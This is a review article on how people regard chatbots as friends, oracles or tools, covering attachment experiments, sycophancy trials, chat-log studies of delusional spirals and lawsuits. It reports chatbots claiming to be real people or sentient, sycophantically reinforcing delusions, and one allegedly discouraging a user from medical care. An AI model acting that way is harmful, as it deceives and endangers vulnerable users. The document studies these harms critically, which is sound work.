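Wongbandue's questions suggest he had doubts, which the chatbot's replies seem to have settled. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. No one else could correct him, because his family learned that the friend was a chatbot only when they looked through his phone the next day.

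Meta had labelled the chatbot with a notice at the top of the conversation that AI generated the messages, and with the letters "AI" in small type under the persona's name. But the first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and the profile carried the blue check mark that Meta uses to show that an account is authentic. The conversation was also in the same inbox as his chats with family and friends. Meta's internal rules at the time did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people. The company declined to comment on the death.

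Wongbandue was out that night because of his false belief, though his fall was an accident. He had not formed a long attachment, since the whole conversation was about a thousand words long. His impairment also makes his case weak evidence of how most users think.

### The make-believe account

The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that people who engage with chatbots are playing make-believe and are not deluded. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) explains that Mallory builds on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which real objects serve as props in a game. Sometimes the players care about the story, and sometimes they use the story to deal with the prop, as when someone points out part of the night sky by calling a group of stars Orion the hunter. Similarly, a user might talk as though a chatbot had opinions because that is a convenient way to use the software.

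The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* describes the work of Tom Roberts, who compares chatbots to characters in films and books. People can cry at a film without trying to rescue anyone in it. Roberts points out that users have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and don't worry that it gets bored while they are away. This would be odd if they sincerely believed the chatbot was a friend with feelings.

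If this account is right, users should drop the pretence when a researcher asks them plainly what the chatbot is. For *Wild dreams and small routines*, Depounti and Natale (2025) interviewed 20 women who used Replika, most of them daily. Some of their answers fit the account well. Melissa (the names are pseudonyms) enjoyed hearing about her Replika's job, "which I know is fictional", and enjoyed its enthusiasm when she planned to mop the floor.

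Other answers are hard to describe as moves in a game. Jessica called her Replika "semi-sentient" because it came up with replies that she had not typed in herself. María thought hers had "a little mind of his own". Cynthia said that her Replika had suffered when the company added filters in February 2023, and that she did not want to cause it pain. All three knew that they were talking to software, and they were telling an interviewer what they thought it was like.

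A reminder that the chatbot was an AI would have been useful to Wongbandue, but such reminders did not always help. Replika sometimes produced the line "I'm an AI, I don't have feelings", and some of the women concluded that the company was preventing it from expressing the feelings it had.

Many of the women were unsure. Cynthia added "Maybe I'm wrong", and another, Taniyah, wondered whether her Replika only pretended to feel. Depounti and Natale borrow the term "low-intensity myth" from the Italian scholar Peppino Ortoleva for a story that people can entertain without firmly committing to it. The term seems to describe these women's attitude better than either belief or pretence. The interviews can't show how common such views are, because the women volunteered through online Replika communities and were keen users.

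*Chatting with Bots* (2024) raises a more theoretical objection, that the make-believe account leaves too little difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator because it treats the chatbot as just a more effective prop. But this objection is about what chatbots can do, and even if it is correct, a user could still be pretending.

A user who only pretends that a chatbot is a friend is not necessarily safe either. Unlike a character in a novel, a chatbot can comment on today's news or the user's marriage. Roberts warns that a friendly fictional character may persuade people of false or unethical things.

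### Confiding and feeling understood

There is good evidence that people confide in chatbots. Replika users often told interviewers that they could speak openly because the chatbot did not judge them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. Users sought emotional or social support in 80% of the donated sessions and engaged in romantic or intimate role-play in 68% of them.

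Of those surveyed, 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one. Some of these people may have been describing a story they were acting out. Others may have started using chatbots for entertainment and continued for companionship, so a user's stated purpose is a poor guide to the relationship.

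Confiding in a friend normally leads to some exchange of care. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, compare conversations with chatbots to what psychologists know about close relationships, in which each person strongly influences the other. A chatbot can affect its user's mood and habits and make the user feel supported. But it has no tangible needs, so the user misses the benefits of making sacrifices for a partner. Users may still regard the relationship as mutual. In one survey Smith and colleagues cite, 88% of 145 Replika users called the chatbot their "partner".

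Some companion chatbots also send messages that express needs. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) felt responsible for their companion's emotional well-being, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. These users did not have the easy conscience that Roberts describes.

People can feel understood by a chatbot without thinking it is like a human. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, asked 52 people at a university in Singapore to spend five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five writing a journal. They rated the technology as more empathetic and more lifelike after the week of conversation, but no more human-like. They also reported higher self-esteem after the journal week than after the chatbot week. The study didn't measure self-esteem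 beforehand, so we can't tell whether the journal raised it or the chatbot lowered it.

### An experiment on attachment

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment. They made five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, using a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned each of their 2,028 participants one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

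On scales from 0 to 100, people who used a warm version of the chatbot placed it 14 points closer to "friend", as opposed to "tool", than people who used a cold version did, although the average participant still considered it more of a tool. The warm group also felt 10 points more understood and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They rated AI 11 points higher for seeming conscious and 5 points higher for actually being conscious, though most still thought it was not conscious.

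Because the assignment was random, we can conclude that the warmth caused these differences. But regarding the chatbot as a friend may not have caused the sadness, since the warmth might have produced both separately.

The attachment differed from a good friendship. Over the month, participants found the warm versions less engaging and felt less understood, yet they grew sadder about parting, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off, as My AI's friendliness had.

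Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. But over four weeks, the warm versions had no measurable effect on the emotional or social health of these ordinary users.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

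In the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The study randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They discussed anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or a set non-personal topic such as how history shaped technology.

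Participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study than at the beginning, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change is strong evidence about the effects of chatbots, because every participant used one. The season or the holidays could have caused the same changes.

Comparisons between the groups are more informative. The table gives the main coefficients, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5. Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it.

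| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Randomized |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Randomized |
| Personal instead of open topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | Randomized |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | Correlation |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | No significant link reported | +0.04 | Correlation |
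| Trusting the chatbot more | No significant link reported | +0.13 | Correlation |

The differences between the randomized groups are small and go against the simple idea that a more human-like chatbot does more harm. People who heard a voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who read text, though this advantage shrank among those who used the chatbot longest each day. The researchers adjusted the comparisons for time spent, but the conditions affected that time, since people in the voice groups talked for longer. This makes the results a little less secure than a plain comparison of randomized groups.

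The results on friendship are correlations. At the end of the month, participants who saw the chatbot as a friend reported less contact with people, more emotional dependence and slightly more compulsive use. They might have become dependent because they saw it as a friend, or the reverse. People who already had little company might have been more prone to both. Fang and colleagues present these links as hypotheses for later experiments to test.

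Participants who thought the chatbot could recognise and respond to their emotions socialised more with people, while those who thought it shared their emotions were more dependent on it.

The trial provides little evidence about extreme use. The average participant spent just over five minutes a day with the chatbot, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, and most participants had never used a companion chatbot.

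Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, later reported another result from the same trial. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or with an AI. Among those who had discussed personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among those who had discussed non-personal topics. Because the researchers had assigned the topics at random, the season can't explain the difference.

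This is some of the best evidence that talking to a chatbot about personal matters changes where people would turn next. But the same group scored lower on emotional dependence than the group with open topics, so people can come to prefer a chatbot for certain conversations without feeling that they need it. The participants also only reported a preference, and they may not act on it.

### Relief from loneliness

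Chatbots can also make people feel better. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness. Kirk's participants were in a slightly better mood after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, though this benefit faded over the month. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, concludes that the strongest evidence of benefit is for chatbots built to deliver therapy, which can reduce symptoms in the short term. There is still little evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness for long.

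Lonely people may feel better after doing almost anything, so chatbot use needs to be compared with another activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, while others played word games. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the trial, it had 183 participants, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of that size could have missed a small benefit or harm.

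### Less time with other people

If a chatbot takes the place of human company, its users should see less of other people over time. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Character.AI users who said they used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, although heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, so loneliness may have preceded their use of it.

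To learn more about the order of events, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for in-person contact, the link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer statistically significant.

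We would expect this result if chatbots displaced people and the loss of company caused the harm. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, together with that year's chatbot use, so the figures would look much the same if people had turned to Character.AI because their friends had moved away. The links were also weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take part in the second survey.

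An interview in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* shows how displacement might happen. When a woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her chatbot companion replied that they might not understand how much it meant to her. A sympathetic human friend might have said the same, but a user who hears this often, and only from the chatbot, could come to think that nobody else understands.

### When the chatbot fails, changes or encourages harm

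An ordinary bad reply can hurt a user who is attached to a chatbot. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told a companion "I feel like you're not listening, and I'm completely heartbroken". Another was sad to be confiding in an AI at all, "because it feels like I have no one else". The second participant's distress seems to have come from the loneliness that led them to the chatbot, rather than from anything the chatbot did wrong.

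Changes to a product affect many users at once. After Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users felt that their companion had become someone else, and they mourned it although the app still worked. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) includes an experiment with users of AI companions. Those who faced a change that made the companion colder reported more than twice as much mourning as those who faced no change (an average of 39 against 16), even when they could restore the original.

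General-purpose chatbots can provoke similar reactions. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research on users who protested against OpenAI's removal of its GPT-4o model, partly because they relied on it for practical tasks and partly because they considered it an irreplaceable companion. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises another study, which examined Reddit posts around 30 changes and shutdowns of AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress and grief rose immediately afterwards, as did posts related to suicide. The most upset users are probably the most likely to post, so these findings don't show how the average user reacted.

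The evidence that attached users suffer when a companion changes is therefore fairly strong. It also counts against Roberts's expectation that users will be relaxed about resets. But grief does not prove that these users believed the chatbot had a mind, since people also grieve when a favourite television series ends.

Evidence is weakest for the most serious step, in which an attached user acts on a chatbot's encouragement and comes to harm. Ho and colleagues cite research in which emotional connection and trust made Replika users susceptible to messages encouraging self-harm and eating disorders. Families have made related claims in court, as in the Garcia lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user. These accounts can show what a chatbot wrote, but not whether the user would have acted differently without the attachment.

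No ethical experiment could test this directly. The closest result comes from Kirk and colleagues, whose measure of reliance covered acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. The warm versions raised reliance by less than 3 points out of 100. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised it by almost 9 points, whichever version people used.

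## When a user treats a chatbot as an all-knowing authority

A user can let a chatbot settle questions about their own life without feeling any attachment to it. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) say that a user treats a language model as an oracle when they ask it for a judgment or decision on a subjective personal question. This includes "Should I quit my job?" but not "How much notice does my contract require?", however much the user trusts the reply, because the answer to the second question doesn't depend on the user's values.

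The definition is based on what people ask and doesn't capture what they believe. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit may obey the reply or weigh it against advice from three friends, and the message would look the same either way.

Cheng and colleagues argue that older oracles helped people mainly because they left them some thinking to do. The Oracle of Delphi gave ambiguous answers that visitors had to interpret, and someone disappointed when a coin lands heads learns that they wanted tails. A chatbot usually gives a specific, confident answer within seconds. Because of sycophancy, that answer may also lean towards what the user already wanted, which a coin toss can't do.

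### Asking for a decision or for help with one

Cheng and colleagues divide personal questions into four tasks. For each task, they describe an oracle role, in which the chatbot makes the judgment, and an alternative role, in which it gives users material to make their own.

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
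| Judging conduct | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

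A small change in wording can turn a request for the chatbot to decide into a request for help with deciding. For example, a user could replace "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" with "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?"

In two public collections of chatbot conversations, more than 90% of the questions about understanding people or judging conduct were oracle-style. This may reflect ordinary speech as much as deference. Some of the alternative phrasings are not how people normally talk, and people also ask a friend "Is she upset with me?" without committing to believe the answer. Questions about what to do were more evenly split, with about 45% asking for a decision.

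### Four years of chat histories

To see whether such questions are becoming more common, Cheng and colleagues asked 52 Americans to upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories. The histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to none.

Among personal questions, the odds that a question was oracle-style grew by a factor of 1.40 each year. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so someone who began with half of their personal questions in this style would reach about 58% a year later. The analysis compared each person with their own earlier messages, so more deferential people joining later can't explain the rise.

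As a share of all prompts, however, oracle-style questions stayed flat. Both results can hold because personal questions can become a smaller part of what someone asks even as the style of those questions changes. Requests for ghost-writing, for example, fell sharply, and when the researchers excluded writing tasks, the oracle-style share of all prompts rose. The number of oracle-style questions per person grew quickly, mostly because people sent about twice as many messages overall each year.

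The rise among personal questions is not yet well established outside this group. All 52 were regular users who had asked chatbots about personal matters and were willing to upload their histories. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the overall share of oracle-style questions did not change significantly. Chatbots also changed over the four years, and people may ask newer ones different questions.

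Requests for interpretation grew fastest, but "interpreter" was one of the software's least reliable labels. Two human annotators checked 30 messages with that label. One agreed with the label on 9 of them, and the other on 14. The broader split between oracle-style and other messages is more reliable, because many of the mislabelled messages belonged to another oracle role. Each annotator agreed with about 78% of the software's oracle-style labels.

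### Users' estimates of their own habits

Before seeing their results, participants ranked the ways they thought they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly picked their most common role. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common uses, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the alternative roles.

Part of this gap may come from the survey's wording. It described the deliberator role as help to "get more information to make a judgment", which could cover much ordinary fact-finding. The software did not count factual questions as personal, so a participant could have answered honestly and still appeared to overestimate.

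Most participants nevertheless accepted the analysis, and 35 expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another explained that they doubted themselves a lot and worried about doing or saying the wrong thing. Nineteen said they intended to use chatbots less as oracles. The tool's names for the two styles, "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", may have encouraged that response, since few people would be proud of a high score on the first. The researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone changed.

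Participants often had practical reasons for bringing personal questions to a chatbot. The most common reason, chosen by 81%, was that it was available when they needed it, and 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person.

### A partner labelled AI and a partner labelled human

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether people ask for decisions more often when they think they are talking to an AI. They asked 520 American adults to discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to request a raise. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Of the messages to partners labelled as AI, 20.0% were oracle-style, compared with 11.1% of messages to partners labelled as human.

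The two partners may have differed in their replies as well as their labels. The "human" was also a language model, but the researchers had instructed it to play a participant and had added delays to make it convincing. A model playing a human might write less polished replies or give opinions differently, and people might respond to that rather than to the label. To reduce this problem, the researchers separately analyzed each participant's second message, which came after a single reply. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, but even one reply could have influenced the next question. Showing people identical replies under both labels would test whether the label itself has an effect.

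The experiment measured how far participants moved towards or away from the option they had favoured. It did not measure harm, and a change of mind may be an improvement. The label made no significant difference to how far participants moved, but those who sent at least one oracle-style message moved more than those who sent none. Asking for a verdict may make people easier to sway, or people who are less sure of themselves may be more likely both to ask and to change their minds.

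Before the conversation, participants in the AI group completed a metaphor for AI. Those whose metaphors were warmer were more likely to ask for judgments. When warmth was higher by one standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), the odds of sending at least one oracle-style message were 55% higher.

This suggests that friend and oracle beliefs can reinforce each other. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as kind may bring it more personal problems, and a satisfying answer may then make it seem wise. The researchers measured the metaphors once and did not try to change them, so the result shows only that warmth and oracle use are correlated. Presenting language models as companions had no clear effect on agreement in the Theta experiment, but that experiment used trivia questions, not personal ones.

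### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

A chatbot's own behaviour could also encourage people to defer to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks.

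The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic approval could do some harm. All three chatbots used GPT-4o. The sycophantic one affirmed the user's views, the challenging one looked for flaws in them, and the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking a side.

People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask people close to them. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

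But they were no more certain of their own views than users of the neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the shift in where people would seek advice was linked to feeling understood, not to certainty. This fits the connection between warmth and using a chatbot as an oracle, and makes it harder to treat "friend" and "oracle" as separate routes to reliance.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent about as much time with other people. So after three weeks they had not withdrawn from the friends and relatives who might disagree with the chatbot. Whether they would over a longer period is unknown.

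Cheng and colleagues later examined 95,405 messages that 1,015 people had sent in this trial. Oracle-style requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% of those to the challenging one and 4.4% of those to the neutral (or "balanced") one. Agreement can't be the whole explanation for these differences, since the rate was about as high with the challenging chatbot. Perhaps people expect verdicts from a chatbot that takes a side, whether or not it is theirs, but not from one that sets out several views. The difference was only about one message in a hundred, and the three groups did not differ in how their use changed over time.

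In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. People can evidently prefer an agreeable chatbot even when they recognise that another offers a more independent opinion.

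### What happens after the answer

Cheng and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice, although it did not improve their well-being. They also cite a study by Marcoccia and colleagues in which AI advice made people less willing to answer "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This is closer to ceding judgment than to merely asking a question, because people gave wrong answers instead of admitting they didn't know.

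Users may not notice when this happens, or may not mind. Cheng and colleagues also describe a study in which Sharma and colleagues searched real conversations for exchanges that could weaken users' control over their own lives. One example was a chatbot writing an emotionally important message for the user to send word for word. Users sometimes rated such exchanges more highly than others. A high rating can mean that the message was good, but can't show whether the user would have chosen those words after thinking about it.

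The evidence on personal conflicts is mixed. Earlier research by Myra Cheng and others found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In a study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person in the conflict no more than those who used a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The studies measured different outcomes, so both results may be right, but together they do not show that flattery generally turns users against other people.

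### Making answers less oracular

If chatbots encourage people to ask for verdicts, developers could try to change how chatbots answer. Cheng and colleagues call an answer oracular if it gives the user an interpretation, a decision or a script. For example, if a user asks "Should I do a PhD?", a chatbot that recommends doing one is giving an oracular answer. It could instead provide facts about PhD programmes or ask what the user hopes to gain.

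The simplest way to reduce oracular answers was to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. This worked in every model tested, while a sentence saying that the user wanted a fast answer increased oracular answers. When the models inferred the user's goal themselves, the large commercial ones chose "fast answer" in 47% to 58% of cases. A general instruction to think about users' long-term goals did not help.

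The second method was to train small models further on pairs of answers to the same question, so that they favoured the less oracular one. This worked about as well as the added sentence, but software that predicts which answers people will like gave lower scores to the models that had become least oracular.

The researchers then showed 198 people pairs of answers, one from before the extra training and one from after it. When asked only which they preferred, people chose the less oracular answer 46% of the time. A separate group, asked to suppose that they wanted to develop their own interpretation, chose it 53% of the time, which was not reliably more than half. A company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate preferences could therefore make it more oracular without intending to.

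Nobody in these tests used the altered models for real decisions, so it is unknown whether people would think more for themselves or just switch to a more decisive chatbot. Less direct answers are also not always better. A person with heart attack symptoms, for example, needs to be told to call an ambulance.

### The delusion feedback loop

A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Some psychiatrists and AI researchers fear that a chatbot that agrees too readily can strengthen one. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, compare the process to the psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Here is how it might develop in a user who suspects that colleagues are plotting:

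1. The user tells the chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when they entered the room.
2. The chatbot, whose training has favoured agreeable replies, treats the suspicion as reasonable.
3. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, although it partly repeats what they wrote.
4. The user becomes more convinced, states the belief more strongly and adds other incidents that seem to fit.
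5. Those messages are now part of the conversation, so the chatbot's next reply is likely to start from the stronger version of the belief.

The cycle can then repeat. If the user also stops talking to people who disagree, it loses an important brake.

Both beliefs could contribute. Seeing a chatbot as an oracle gives its confirmation authority, while seeing it as a friend may make the user reluctant to doubt that confirmation. Dohnány and colleagues emphasise the emotional relationship, but they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people easier to influence. They cite a study using general knowledge questions in which seeing chatbots as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing them as conscious did.

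Researchers tested whether a user and a chatbot can make each other more paranoid, using 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six styles, from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that language models can produce the pattern, but no real users took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to feed the paranoia.

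### Evidence from clinics and chat logs

Evidence from real patients is more limited. *Technological folie à deux* reports similar dynamics among people with emerging psychosis or mania in the British clinics of two psychiatrists who co-wrote it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a published account of a single patient and a review by Olsen and colleagues of psychiatrists' notes, which identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such notes can alert doctors to a problem but rarely establish its cause.

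Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages, and the researchers checked a sample. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

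In one log, a user's belief and a chatbot's replies built on each other. At the user's request, the chatbot wrote a ritual text meant to preserve its personality. The user pasted the text into new conversations and kept revising it. Eventually the chatbot replied that the text had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". By pasting in the text, the user had supplied much of what seemed to be fresh evidence from each conversation.

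Chatbots' claims to be sentient and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues note that such messages may keep people talking, or may appear because people have talked for a long time. The study included only logs with signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so its figures don't show how often chatbot use leads to delusions, or whether 80% is an unusual rate of sycophancy for long personal conversations.

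### Cause and prior illness

The main dispute is whether chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness already present or developing. Psychosis can lead people to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated, which may lead them to use chatbots more. Intense use could therefore be an early symptom of an illness as well as a contributor to it. Technology also featured in delusions long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who believed a machine was influencing them.

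According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, the Guardian reported on a March 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* which found that chatbots may validate or amplify delusional beliefs, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis. Researchers had not established whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people with no prior vulnerability, a question the press label "AI psychosis" tends to obscure.

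A chatbot may have contributed to the harm even if the user was already ill. The person might have become unwell anyway but recovered sooner, or acted less dangerously, if the chatbot had challenged them. To find out, researchers would need to know how people were before they began using a chatbot heavily, which they usually can't learn from the logs of people who volunteer after a crisis.

### The pastor's lawsuit

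Scott Winters, a former pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). He alleges that he deferred to ChatGPT about his health until he nearly died. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote and which quotes the messages they selected.

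Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. He had spent years seeking explanations for digestive and pelvic problems and felt that doctors had dismissed him. His questions about health became more personal. In October 2024 ChatGPT advised him to see a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh, but his lawyers allege that such advice became rarer as he used it more. By March 2025 it was recommending doses of supplements.

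In June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell while preaching and had to stop the service. An emergency crew examined him and said he seemed stable. He then spent most of his time in a recliner. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to keep resting. It told him that his "recliner-based micro-recovery" was exactly what was "buying your future". When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

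The replies also used the language of his faith, and one described completing some stretches and breathing exercises as "a form of worship". If the allegations are accurate, it would be hard to say whether Winters stayed in the chair because he trusted the chatbot as a medical authority or as a spiritual companion. His case differs from most oracle use in that doctors can often tell afterwards that a diagnosis was wrong, while nobody can prove that a person was wrong to quit a job.

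On 13 July Winters called an ambulance, and doctors found large blood clots in both lungs. They attributed the clots to his lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. The next day, according to the complaint, ChatGPT encouraged Winters to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. When he replied that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, it warned that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation".

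In Tech Justice Law's press release *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, one of the pastor's lawyers argues that ChatGPT "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility". In a statement to CBS News, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care.

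Even if every quoted message is genuine, the cause is hard to establish. Winters was often too dizzy to walk, so he might have stayed in the recliner without any encouragement. His doctors thought that earlier, smaller clots might have caused the symptoms that he and ChatGPT had put down to dysautonomia. The emergency crew's assessment may also have reassured him. He was already avoiding the hospital when ChatGPT praised him for it, so ChatGPT may have been approving a decision he had already made. The earlier messages matter more because they could show whether he first got the idea of staying at home from ChatGPT.

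## Whether regarding a chatbot as a tool protects the user

Treating a chatbot as a tool is an obvious remedy if people get into trouble by treating it as a friend or an oracle. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue for this remedy in *Tool or Companion?*, which interprets existing research from psychiatry, psychology and network science and presents no new data.

### The case for the tool belief

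According to this argument, people who see a chatbot as a tool use it for a particular job and have clear expectations of it, while those who see it as a social partner may start to depend on it for things that humans normally do for each other, such as calming someone down. Maurich Novelli and colleagues associate blurring the line between tool and social partner with emotional dependence, worsening psychiatric symptoms, stronger delusions, withdrawal from other people and, in some cases, self-harm.

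In their account, the problem starts with the chatbot's design, because its warm manner encourages users to think that it cares, so they tell it more. A friend who listened every night would eventually get tired, disagree or want something in return, but a chatbot never does, so nothing limits how much someone uses it. It also often confirms the user's existing worries.

They expect the damage to vary from person to person. Someone with paranoid thoughts may become more convinced of them, while an anxious person may keep asking for reassurance. They think chatbots amplify existing vulnerabilities rather than directly cause mental illness.

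Psychologists have proposed that the human brain treats the company of others as its normal condition and relies on it to manage stress. As part of their argument, Maurich Novelli and colleagues suggest that someone who is used to company that is always available and requires nothing in return may find human company harder work. They call this "asymmetric coregulation", label it conjecture, and leave it for others to test.

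They accept several uses of chatbots for mental health: journaling, symptom tracking, teaching people about their condition, and temporary support for those waiting to see a professional. They cite a randomized trial by Heinz and colleagues in which a chatbot that experts had fine-tuned reduced depression and anxiety. The trial is good evidence for a chatbot built for treatment, but it doesn't show that patients improved because they thought of the chatbot as a tool.

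They want designers to limit features that encourage one-sided attachment, and clinicians to pay attention to how vulnerable patients use chatbots. They also want researchers to follow conversations over time instead of grading single replies, and to check whether a chatbot directs users to human help as risk increases. Most of these proposals would change the product or the care around it, so they might make users safer without changing what users believe a chatbot is.

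### Tools that nobody checks

Comparing a chatbot to a calculator is misleading, and someone who does so may trust the chatbot's answers without checking them, as people have good reason to do with a calculator's. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) explains that a student who hands over the arithmetic to a calculator still has to work out what to calculate, whereas a student using a chatbot can hand over the reasoning as well.

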